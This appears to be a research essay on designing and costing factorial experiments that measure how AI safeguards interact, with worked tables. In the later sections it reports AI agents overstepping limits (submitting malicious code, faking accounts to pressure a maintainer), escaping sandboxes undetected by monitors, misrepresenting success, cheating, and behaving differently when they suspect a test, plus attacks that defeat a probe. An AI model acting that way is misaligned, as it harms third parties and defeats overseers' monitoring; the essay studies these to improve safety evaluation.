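| No effect in one setting | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Chatbot, case 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Chatbot, case 2 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 1 |

If the calculation uses each cell's own rate, case 1 needs about 135 requests per cell to detect A's main effect and about 1,215 to detect the interaction. Case 2 needs about 105 per cell for either. Complete redundancy between two safeguards, which a developer would very much want to know about, is therefore one of the easiest interactions to detect, while partial overlap requires far more requests.

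Gelman calls the half-size assumption a useful starting point, and he is thinking of medical or psychological treatments whose effects are fairly consistent across groups of people. Two filters that catch the same attacks are not treatments of that kind. A developer should base the sample size on the size of interaction that would change a decision, not on the factor of 16.

Researchers in other fields often skip this step. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types by shape and calculates a sample size for each. It also reviews 159 studies from influential psychology journals and finds a median power of 18% to detect interactions of a typical size.

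### Reusing requests and testing many pairs

The calculation above gives each cell a separate sample of requests. Sending the same requests to all four versions is usually better, because a difficult request then affects every cell and partly cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between any two cells' results, the standard error of the interaction becomes

2√(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n)

Alotaibi and Ahmed's two attacks on an undefended model had a correlation of 0.62. At that correlation, an evaluation with 500 shared requests could detect an interaction of 4.6 points instead of 7.5, the same gain as using 2.6 times as many separate requests. The highest correlation for any pair that included their guard model was 0.11, which lowers the detectable interaction only to 7.1 points, so reusing requests helps least with the strongest safeguards.

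Psychologists get a similar benefit from testing the same people in several conditions. In the simulations in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, doing this for one of the factors increased power by 75%. Evaluators can easily do the same with AI models, which don't get tired or remember the previous condition. Most already reuse their tasks across conditions, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

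That paper also warns against treating an AI judge's raw scores as exact. A judge that mislabels the same share of safe answers in every cell only slightly shrinks the estimated interaction. But if the judge makes more mistakes on answers that a filter has rewritten, it can make an interaction appear where none exists, and a larger sample won't remove that error.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If all 45 pairs of ten components are tested at the 5% significance level, at least one will probably look significant even if none interact. The simplest correction divides that level by the number of tests. For the ten pairs among five safeguards, keeping 80% power after this correction takes about 70% more requests.

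Gelman worries that researchers who find no main effect will search the interactions for something to report. A developer could likewise find that a filter makes no overall difference, then announce that it works on one model. Registering the important pairs in advance limits this kind of searching and leaves fewer tests to correct for.

### From runs to dollars

The cost of a run varies far more than any of these statistical factors. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the cost of 242 agent runs on a public leaderboard at about $46,000 in API fees, the charges for using a model over the internet. Each run is one pass by one agent over one benchmark, and the average cost per run is about $190. At that price, running every cell once would cost about $760 for a two-by-two grid and about $62,000 for a 324-cell grid like the one for CMA-ES.

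That average combines very different benchmarks and models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The 324 cells would cost about $7,000 at the median price for TAU-bench Airline and about $917,000 at the price of the most expensive GAIA run.

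The average also leaves out repeated runs, since most of these benchmarks recorded one attempt per task. It excludes staff time and the cost of building each version of the system, which could be the largest expense if a cell needs a separately trained model. The 50 tasks in two of these benchmarks are too few to detect any but the largest interactions. The full SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 for one pass over it with three frontier models. Four cells would cost about $2,900 to $3,700, and 324 cells about $232,000 to $303,000.

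All of these benchmarks measure capability. Asking a model one safety question and classifying its answer should cost much less per task than running an agent through dozens of steps, but testing against a determined attacker can cost much more. A two-by-two grid would cost $56,000 if the attacker had $14,000 to spend on each cell, and FAR.AI thinks $14,000 would probably not be enough to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models.

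Grids can also be cheap. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* includes an eight-cell test of a coding agent on 30 tasks with a low-cost model, and the whole test cost less than $20. Price is therefore a reason to limit some grids, but not to reject them in general.

### When identical runs differ

Agents add another source of error because the same agent can do a task well once and badly the next time. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation on a single task, which was to improve a working program that predicts flight delays. They scored each coding agent's improved program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

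The main experiment ran three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two models, 52 times per pairing. The six pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so one run was a poor estimate of a pairing's average. Even with three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings on the same model scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons.

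They also ran the three scaffolds 52 times each on a larger model from the same family as one of the original two. To estimate how many runs a comparison needs, they used

runs of each = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

This 16 comes from requiring two noisy averages to differ by 2.8 standard errors, since 2 × 2.8² is about 16. It is unrelated to Gelman's 16. An interaction involves four averages, so the corresponding number is 32. The last two rows of the table use 32 and are not from the study.

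| Comparison | Observed difference | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst scaffold, larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best against worst scaffold, smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |
| Benefit of the larger model, pi against OpenCode | 0.0097 | 37 |
| Benefit of the larger model, Hermes against OpenCode | 0.0012 | About 2,400 |

The larger model improved pi's score by 0.0152 and OpenCode's by 0.0055. The difference between those gains, 0.0097, is the interaction. It is about as large as the upgrade's average benefit and twice what Gelman's assumption would predict. It remained significant after a correction for comparing three pairs of scaffolds. But the choice of pairs was exploratory, and on flights from a later year the scaffolds' gains no longer clearly differed.

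The correction did change another result. When the models were replaced with one from a different family, the difference between Hermes's and OpenCode's gains was two standard errors from zero. That would just count as significant by itself, but it was not significant after the correction.

A few bad runs can also increase the number of runs a test needs. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Including them would raise the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, which would increase the number of runs needed by about 55%.

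The study covers one machine-learning task, so other evaluations may need a different number of runs. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out some of this noise, but adding tasks on one model and scaffold can't show whether an interaction also occurs with other models or scaffolds.

### Testing half of the cells

A fractional design is the classical way to shrink a grid. The simulator study tested four components that help a coding agent write input files for scientific simulators:

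- retrieval, which lets the agent search the documentation
- an exit check, which stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file
- a validator, which the agent can choose to run while working
- memory, a short cheat sheet in the agent's instructions

A full grid would have 16 cells. The study used the eight in which an even number of components are on. Its main score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's file matches a correct one and is averaged over 17 tasks and three runs.

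| Components on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.910 |
| Retrieval and exit check | 0.857 |
| Retrieval and validator | 0.893 |
| Retrieval and memory | 0.885 |
| Exit check and validator | 0.917 |
| Exit check and memory | 0.919 |
| Validator and memory | 0.921 |
| All four | 0.885 |

Each component is on in four cells and off in four. On average, retrieval lowered the score by 0.037, while the other three each changed it by 0.011 or less. In this design, interactions between two components do not bias these estimates of the main effects.

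It can't keep the interactions apart from one another. To estimate the interaction between retrieval and the exit check, a researcher compares cells where both have the same setting with cells where their settings differ. But since every tested cell has an even number of components on, whenever retrieval and the exit check match, the validator and memory match too. The same eight numbers therefore produce one estimate, about −0.02, which is the sum of two interactions. There are three such sums:

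| First interaction | Second interaction | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and exit check | Validator and memory | −0.02 |
| Retrieval and validator | Exit check and memory | +0.01 |
| Retrieval and memory | Exit check and validator | Close to 0 |

The variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.018 for each sum, so none is distinguishable from zero. Even a sum clearly different from zero would have been ambiguous. To show the weakness of one-at-a-time ablation, the paper gives the example of retrieval and the exit check helping only in combination. Attributing that effect to those two components using the paper's own fractional design would have required assuming that the validator and memory don't interact.

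The study also ran one cell from the missing half, with every component on except retrieval. Adding up the main effects predicts a score of 0.923, and the measured score was 0.911, a difference within run-to-run noise. When main effects dominate, a fraction of the grid can predict untested combinations reasonably well.

Statisticians classify fractions by their resolution, which indicates which effects a design can't separate. The simulator study used Resolution IV. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes Resolution V, which separates all pairwise interactions from one another if no three components interact. For ten on-off components, a standard Resolution V design needs 128 of the 1,024 cells.

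The full grid in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) shows how well such a fraction might work in practice. It covers all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, tested on 100 questions with a small model. The 16 cells with an odd number of components on form a Resolution V design, and so do the other 16, so the effects can be calculated separately from each half. The most important component raised the score by 0.158 in one half and 0.165 in the other. But seven of the ten pairwise interactions are positive in one half and negative in the other. The largest interaction in the full grid, +0.031, is +0.058 in one half and +0.004 in the other.

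One reason is that the interactions were small. Main effects account for about 92% of the variance among the 32 scores, pairwise interactions for only 2%, and larger combinations and chance for the remaining 6%. This pattern is very different from the CMA-ES grid's, and 100 questions were too few to measure such small interactions.

Dropping cells doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a given precision. In a balanced grid of on-off components, every run contributes to every estimate, so precision depends on the total number of runs. The 2,000 requests that can detect a 7.5-point interaction in a two-by-two test could also detect an interaction of that size between any pair of components in a 32-cell grid, with about 62 requests in each cell. Each cell therefore doesn't need a whole benchmark. Running only a fraction of the cells mainly saves the work of building different versions,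 so it is most useful when some components are training steps.

### A full grid of three tools

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools. The tools were feedback from the Lean compiler, a search tool for definitions, and a specialised translation model. The agent translated 400 theorems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An AI judge decided whether each translation that compiled kept the original meaning.

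| Tools | Faithful translations without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Neither search nor translator | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Translator | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Search and translator | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Compiler feedback had a main effect of +32.3 points, search +6.8 and the translator +0.9. Search added 12.4 points without feedback and 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1. In a leave-one-out test on the full system, removing search would have lowered the score by 1.75 points, so search would have looked almost useless. The grid shows that search is valuable to anyone who can't run the compiler.

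Zhang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the main effects, about 3 to 4 points on either side, but none for the interactions. Doubling that width as an estimate for the interactions gives roughly 6 to 7 points on either side. The interaction between feedback and search is well outside that range. The interaction between feedback and the translator is borderline at −5.9 points, so the claim that the translator hurts once feedback is available needs more evidence.

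This grid also shows that testing too small a fraction of the cells can be badly misleading. If the researchers had tested only the four cells with an even number of tools, the translator would have appeared to add 6.5 points. With only the other four cells, it would have appeared to subtract 4.6 points. The translator's main effect is close to zero, but a four-cell fraction of a three-component grid mixes the interaction between feedback and search into the estimate of that effect.

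In the cell with no tools, Zhang and colleagues took a single answer from the model, while in the other seven cells the agent worked in several steps. Part of the apparent benefit of adding a first tool could therefore come from the extra steps. Neither this study nor the simulator study measured safety, so they are evidence about how to run a grid on an AI agent, not about how strongly safeguards interact.

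### Partial pooling

Statistical models can also get more out of the same runs. If a developer measures an interaction on several models or types of task, each separate estimate may be too noisy to use, while a single average would hide real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each estimate towards the group average. In the simplest version,

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

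with w = τ²/(τ² + s²). Here s is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and τ measures how much the true effects differ between groups. A noisy estimate gets a small w and moves a long way. A precise one barely moves.

The Lean study covered four fields of mathematics, with 100 theorems each. The interactions between feedback and search in the four fields were −13.5, −11, −9 and −5.5 points, based on by-field results that differ slightly from the overall ones. Each interaction has a standard error of about 7, so chance alone could easily produce this much spread, and partial pooling would put all four close to −10. The main effect of feedback was +53 points in complex analysis and between +19 and +30 in the other fields. That spread is large compared with the standard error of about 3.5, so pooling would leave those estimates nearly unchanged.

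Models that do this are called hierarchical. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a framework for applying them to AI evaluations. The framework is designed for costly tests whose results have several levels, such as repeated attempts within tasks. Its software analyses logs from Inspect, a program for running AI evaluations.

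Gelman notes that the factor of 16 doesn't generally apply to estimates of this kind. With many pairs of safeguards, a hierarchical model can also pull all the interaction estimates towards zero, which reduces false alarms.

The gain depends on the groups being similar, which is a risky assumption for safety. Suppose a filter lowers the unsafe-response rate by 5 points on average but appears to raise it by 10 on one model. If s and τ are equal, w is one half and the pooled estimate for that model is +2.5. If the reversal is real, pooling has hidden most of it. Safeguards sometimes have opposite effects on different models, so a report that uses partial pooling should also print the original estimates. Large reversals are worth retesting on the affected model.

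### Smaller sets of tasks

The other way to save money is to run fewer tasks. Ndzomga suggests keeping only tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of their attempts. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks and barely changed how the agents ranked. Predicting the agents' actual scores was much harder, especially for new scaffolds. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variance in scores when the test included familiar scaffolds, but 65% when the scaffold was new. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

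An interaction depends on the distances between scores, so preserving their ranking isn't enough to preserve the interaction. In this invented example, the smaller set ranks the four versions in the same order as the full set but shows an interaction that the full set doesn't.

| Invented unsafe-response rates | Neither | A only | B only | A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 20% | 12% | 10% | 2% | 0 points |
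| Selected requests | 60% | 40% | 35% | 25% | +10 points |

Selecting requests by past results could also discard the ones that show the most important interactions. In case 2 of the invented chatbots, 15% of the requests get an unsafe response only when both safeguards are off. If the past results come from deployed systems with working safeguards, those requests look too easy and the filter discards them. Testing on the remaining requests can't show that the two safeguards are redundant. To avoid this, a developer would have to select requests using results from every cell, which requires running the grid first.

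Even deciding which of two agents is better can take most of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to see how many tasks would have led to the same decision as the full set. To count as enough, the tasks had to produce few wrong decisions, cover every category, and leave no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks and tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and 95% wasn't enough for the related SWE-bench Lite. Estimating an interaction will usually take more tasks than these decisions did, because it compares two differences instead of measuring one.

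Stopping runs early has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an agent would succeed and ended each run once confidence in the prediction was high. This saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps and changed each agent's success rate by only one or two points on average. But an interaction combines four success rates, so one-point errors in each can add up to a four-point error in the interaction.

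None of these studies tested whether its shortcut preserves interactions. A random sample of tasks, with the same tasks in every cell, is safer because it doesn't favour any version of the system. The loss of precision is also predictable, since running a quarter of the tasks doubles the standard error.

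## How AI systems differ from optimisation algorithms as things to test

Even if test runs were free, a developer might learn less about an AI system from a grid than an optimisation researcher learns about CMA-ES. Optimisation grids benefit from five conditions unrelated to cost, and AI evaluations only partly meet each one.

| Condition | Optimisation algorithm | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can switch components separately | Each option is a setting in one program | True of most filters and scaffolds, but a training choice may need a new model |
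| The test doesn't react | A function returns the same value whichever components are on | Attackers adapt, and models may suspect a test |
| Testers know the target | Error is the distance to a known optimum | Benchmarks stand in for harms they don't observe |
| Outcomes vary enough to compare | Every run returns an error | Serious failures may not occur in any run |
| The object lasts | Anyone can rerun the same algorithm years later | Developers replace models within months |

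### Switching components, and who can do it

Testers can't switch off refusal training the way they can switch off one of the modules that Nikolikj and colleagues studied, because refusal training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. They need a second model without that training, and developers don't always explain what that model is. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term.

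Outside evaluators depend on the developer for such versions, which Bowen and colleagues lacked in 2025. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based its pre-release findings about Mythos 5.2 on API access to an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic. A version with every safeguard off fills only one cell of an ablation grid. To learn whether two safeguards overlap, an outsider also needs a version with each one on alone.

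Filling the cell without safeguards can also be dangerous, which is never true of testing on a BBOB function. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm, but a full grid would need as many runs in this cell as in any other.

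A defender of grids can reply that developers should use grids for the components they can switch on and off, and study training choices on smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues studied data filtering this way. They had to train each model separately on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To save computing power, they stopped training once the models could answer half the questions on a public biology test, and they skipped the usual training to follow instructions.

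Such savings could remove the interactions that matter in larger models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open models distinguish test conversations from real ones. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to 0.5. The best model, with 14 billion, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction training raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

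A small model without instruction training is therefore poorly suited to studying how a safeguard affects a model's suspicion of being tested. Results on data filtering may transfer better to large models, since removing a subject from the training data should reduce a model's knowledge of it at any size, but that too is a guess until someone tests it on a large model.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who meets a new filter rewrites the attack, whereas a BBOB function doesn't change when a researcher switches on elitism. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards, the middle-layer probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Yet it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved the probe's readings into the range for harmless text. A test on ordinary harmful prompts could have made this probe look like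 a strong safeguard.

A grid therefore measures different things depending on whether every cell gets the same prompts or a fresh attack. With the same prompts, the interaction shows how the safeguards combine on those prompts. With a fresh attack in each cell, it also reflects how well the attacker copes with each combination. An engineer looking for a redundant filter may learn more from shared prompts, while a company that expects determined attackers needs results from fresh attacks.

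Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the particular combination of stack, attacker and target model. A grid can account for this by treating the attacker as another component, with two or three attack methods as its settings and a stated search budget for each. It would still leave out any attacks invented later.

### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs, a figure the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reports in its summary, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some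 of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic looked for cases in which Mythos 5.2's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

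It is hard to predict how telling a model about a test will change its behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their answers, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

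Suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated UK AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

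A component that changes how often a model suspects it is being tested will confound the grid. For example, a hypothetical agent does something unsafe in 20% of runs when it treats the situation as real and in 5% when it suspects a test. A training step lowers the first rate to 10% and doesn't change the second. A notice that the agent's actions are monitored has no direct effect on either rate, but it raises the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test from 40% to 80%. In real use, the agent never suspects a test.

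| Invented unsafe-action rates | Neither | Notice only | Training only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Measured in the grid | 14% | 8% | 8% | 6% | +4 points |

The grid wrongly suggests that, in real use, the notice alone would lower the rate of unsafe actions by 6 points and would be partly redundant with the training step. If the agent instead suspected a test in 96% of runs in every cell, the training step would lower the rate only from 5.6% to 5.2% and would look almost worthless, even though it halves unsafe actions in real use.

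This argument is an inference, since no published grid of safeguards appears to have recorded suspicion in each cell, but there is evidence for parts of it. Instruction training makes models better at detecting tests, and 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored. However, Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between their measures of awareness was significant, so a component that improves detection needn't change behaviour.

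Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in the hacking scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two evaluators disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation.

Developers could respond by measuring suspicion in every cell, or by adding a mention of testing to the grid as a component. They could also make the tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes taking de-identified conversations with a recent model and replaying them with the new one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of simulation among the company's methods. But outsiders rarely have access to such conversations, and old conversations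 may not contain the situations in which a more capable model would fail.

### Benchmarks that stand in for harm

Unlike a BBOB function, a safety benchmark has no known optimum to measure against. O'Brien and colleagues used a test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Gringras describes bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as proxy safety properties. Choosing a proxy is difficult even for a careful researcher. Gringras registered one set of questions as a sycophancy test, later realised that it measured factual recall, and kept it as a control.

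A benchmark is an imperfect proxy, and a component that changes what it measures distorts the grid, much as an unreliable AI judge does. One of Gringras's scaffolds, map-reduce, splits up a question, sends the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score across all models and benchmarks by 7.3 points. But the first step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering open-ended questions, and a change of format alone can shift scores by about 5 to 20 points.

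In another experiment, Gringras used a scaffold that showed every copy the full question. The results form a two-by-two grid of format and scaffold, with 1,100 answers in each cell.

| Answers scored as safe or correct | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 | 772 |
| Open-ended | 843 | 837 |

The format affected the score but the scaffold had little effect, and the interaction between them was about −0.5 points. Gringras cautions that this scaffold can't replace the original map-reduce one, so the experiment doesn't prove that the missing options caused the whole 7.3-point loss. But it shows how a grid can help determine whether a component changed the model's behaviour or the test.

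The scoring method can be a component too. Using a keyword search for refusals instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings. Nayan and colleagues found 21 significant framing effects among 140 when they used an AI judge, but only one when they used a keyword rule. Including the scorer in a grid would reveal such disagreements, but only evidence from outside the benchmark can show which scorer better measures the harm people care about.

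### Failures too rare to compare

An optimisation run always returns an error value, so a researcher can compare any two variants, but safety tests often record no failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that on a strongly protected model the failure rates of several safeguards approach zero, which leaves the correlations between them "undefined, not small". Likewise, when none of the four cells in a grid records a failure, the additive interaction is 0 and the ratio is 0/0, and neither shows whether the safeguards overlap.

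The worst failures can be extremely rare. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, about 2 in 100,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident in transcripts that this search missed. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts, many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, found no others as severe.

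Less serious failures are more common. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the AI research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success.

The table applies these rates to a test of two safeguards that each halve the failure rate, as in case 1 of the invented chatbots. It assumes 80% power and a separate sample for each cell.

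| Failure rate with neither safeguard | Runs per cell needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,215 |
| 2% | About 13,900 |
| 0.002% | About 14 million |

When failures are rare, evaluators can build situations that provoke them. UK AISI's hacking exercise produced unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs, which is often enough to make a grid practical. The results would then describe how the safeguards combine under provocation, and a developer would have to assume that the safeguards combine in the same way when failures are rare.

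Evaluators can also count only the runs in which a model attempts something unsafe. In UK AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version without safeguards. The 45% figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's runs. If refusals were equally common in this sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape.

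Excluding refusals would be a problem in a grid that has refusal training as a component. Switching off the training would add attempts from runs that the model would otherwise have refused. If those attempts were easier or harder to detect, the monitor's success rate would change even though the monitor was the same. Counting every run avoids this false interaction between the training and the monitor, but gives a lower failure rate.

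### How long a result lasts

Researchers can rerun any of the 324 CMA-ES variants at any time, and Nikolikj and colleagues could analyse an earlier study's data without worrying that the algorithm had changed. AI results become outdated much faster. Gringras's October 2026 paper covers model versions from February, including Claude Opus 4.6. By mid-November, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5.

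This would matter less if interactions stayed the same from one version to the next, but no published study appears to have tested that by repeating a grid of safeguards on successive versions of a model. The closest evidence is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026). It took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

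| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The interaction between the prompt line and the model version is large both in points (−23) and as a ratio (0.22). Anthropic released these models about two months apart, and a developer who had learned from the first that mentioning a test makes little difference would have been wrong about the second. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, covers one environment and one wording, and tests a prompt line rather than a safeguard.

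Models' suspicion that they are being tested doesn't change steadily either. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic's measure of such awareness rose across its own recent models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Apollo looked at what models wrote and Anthropic examined its models' internal states, and a model may write less about a test without detecting it less often.

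Safeguards also improve. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, states that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. If refusal training accounts for part of such a gain, an unchanged output filter has fewer unsafe answers to catch. The filter's effect in points would then shrink, and its interaction with the training could also change.

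Optimisation results don't transfer automatically either, because the share of variance due to interactions changes with the budget and the number of dimensions. But with CMA-ES, researchers can check an old result or extend it to a new setting. A developer could get some of the same benefit by automating a small grid, running it on every release, and testing whether the previous interactions still hold. This would work well for filters and scaffolds that are used across several models. Outsiders can check old results only while the developer keeps the old versions available, so a published grid should give the model version and test date for every cell.
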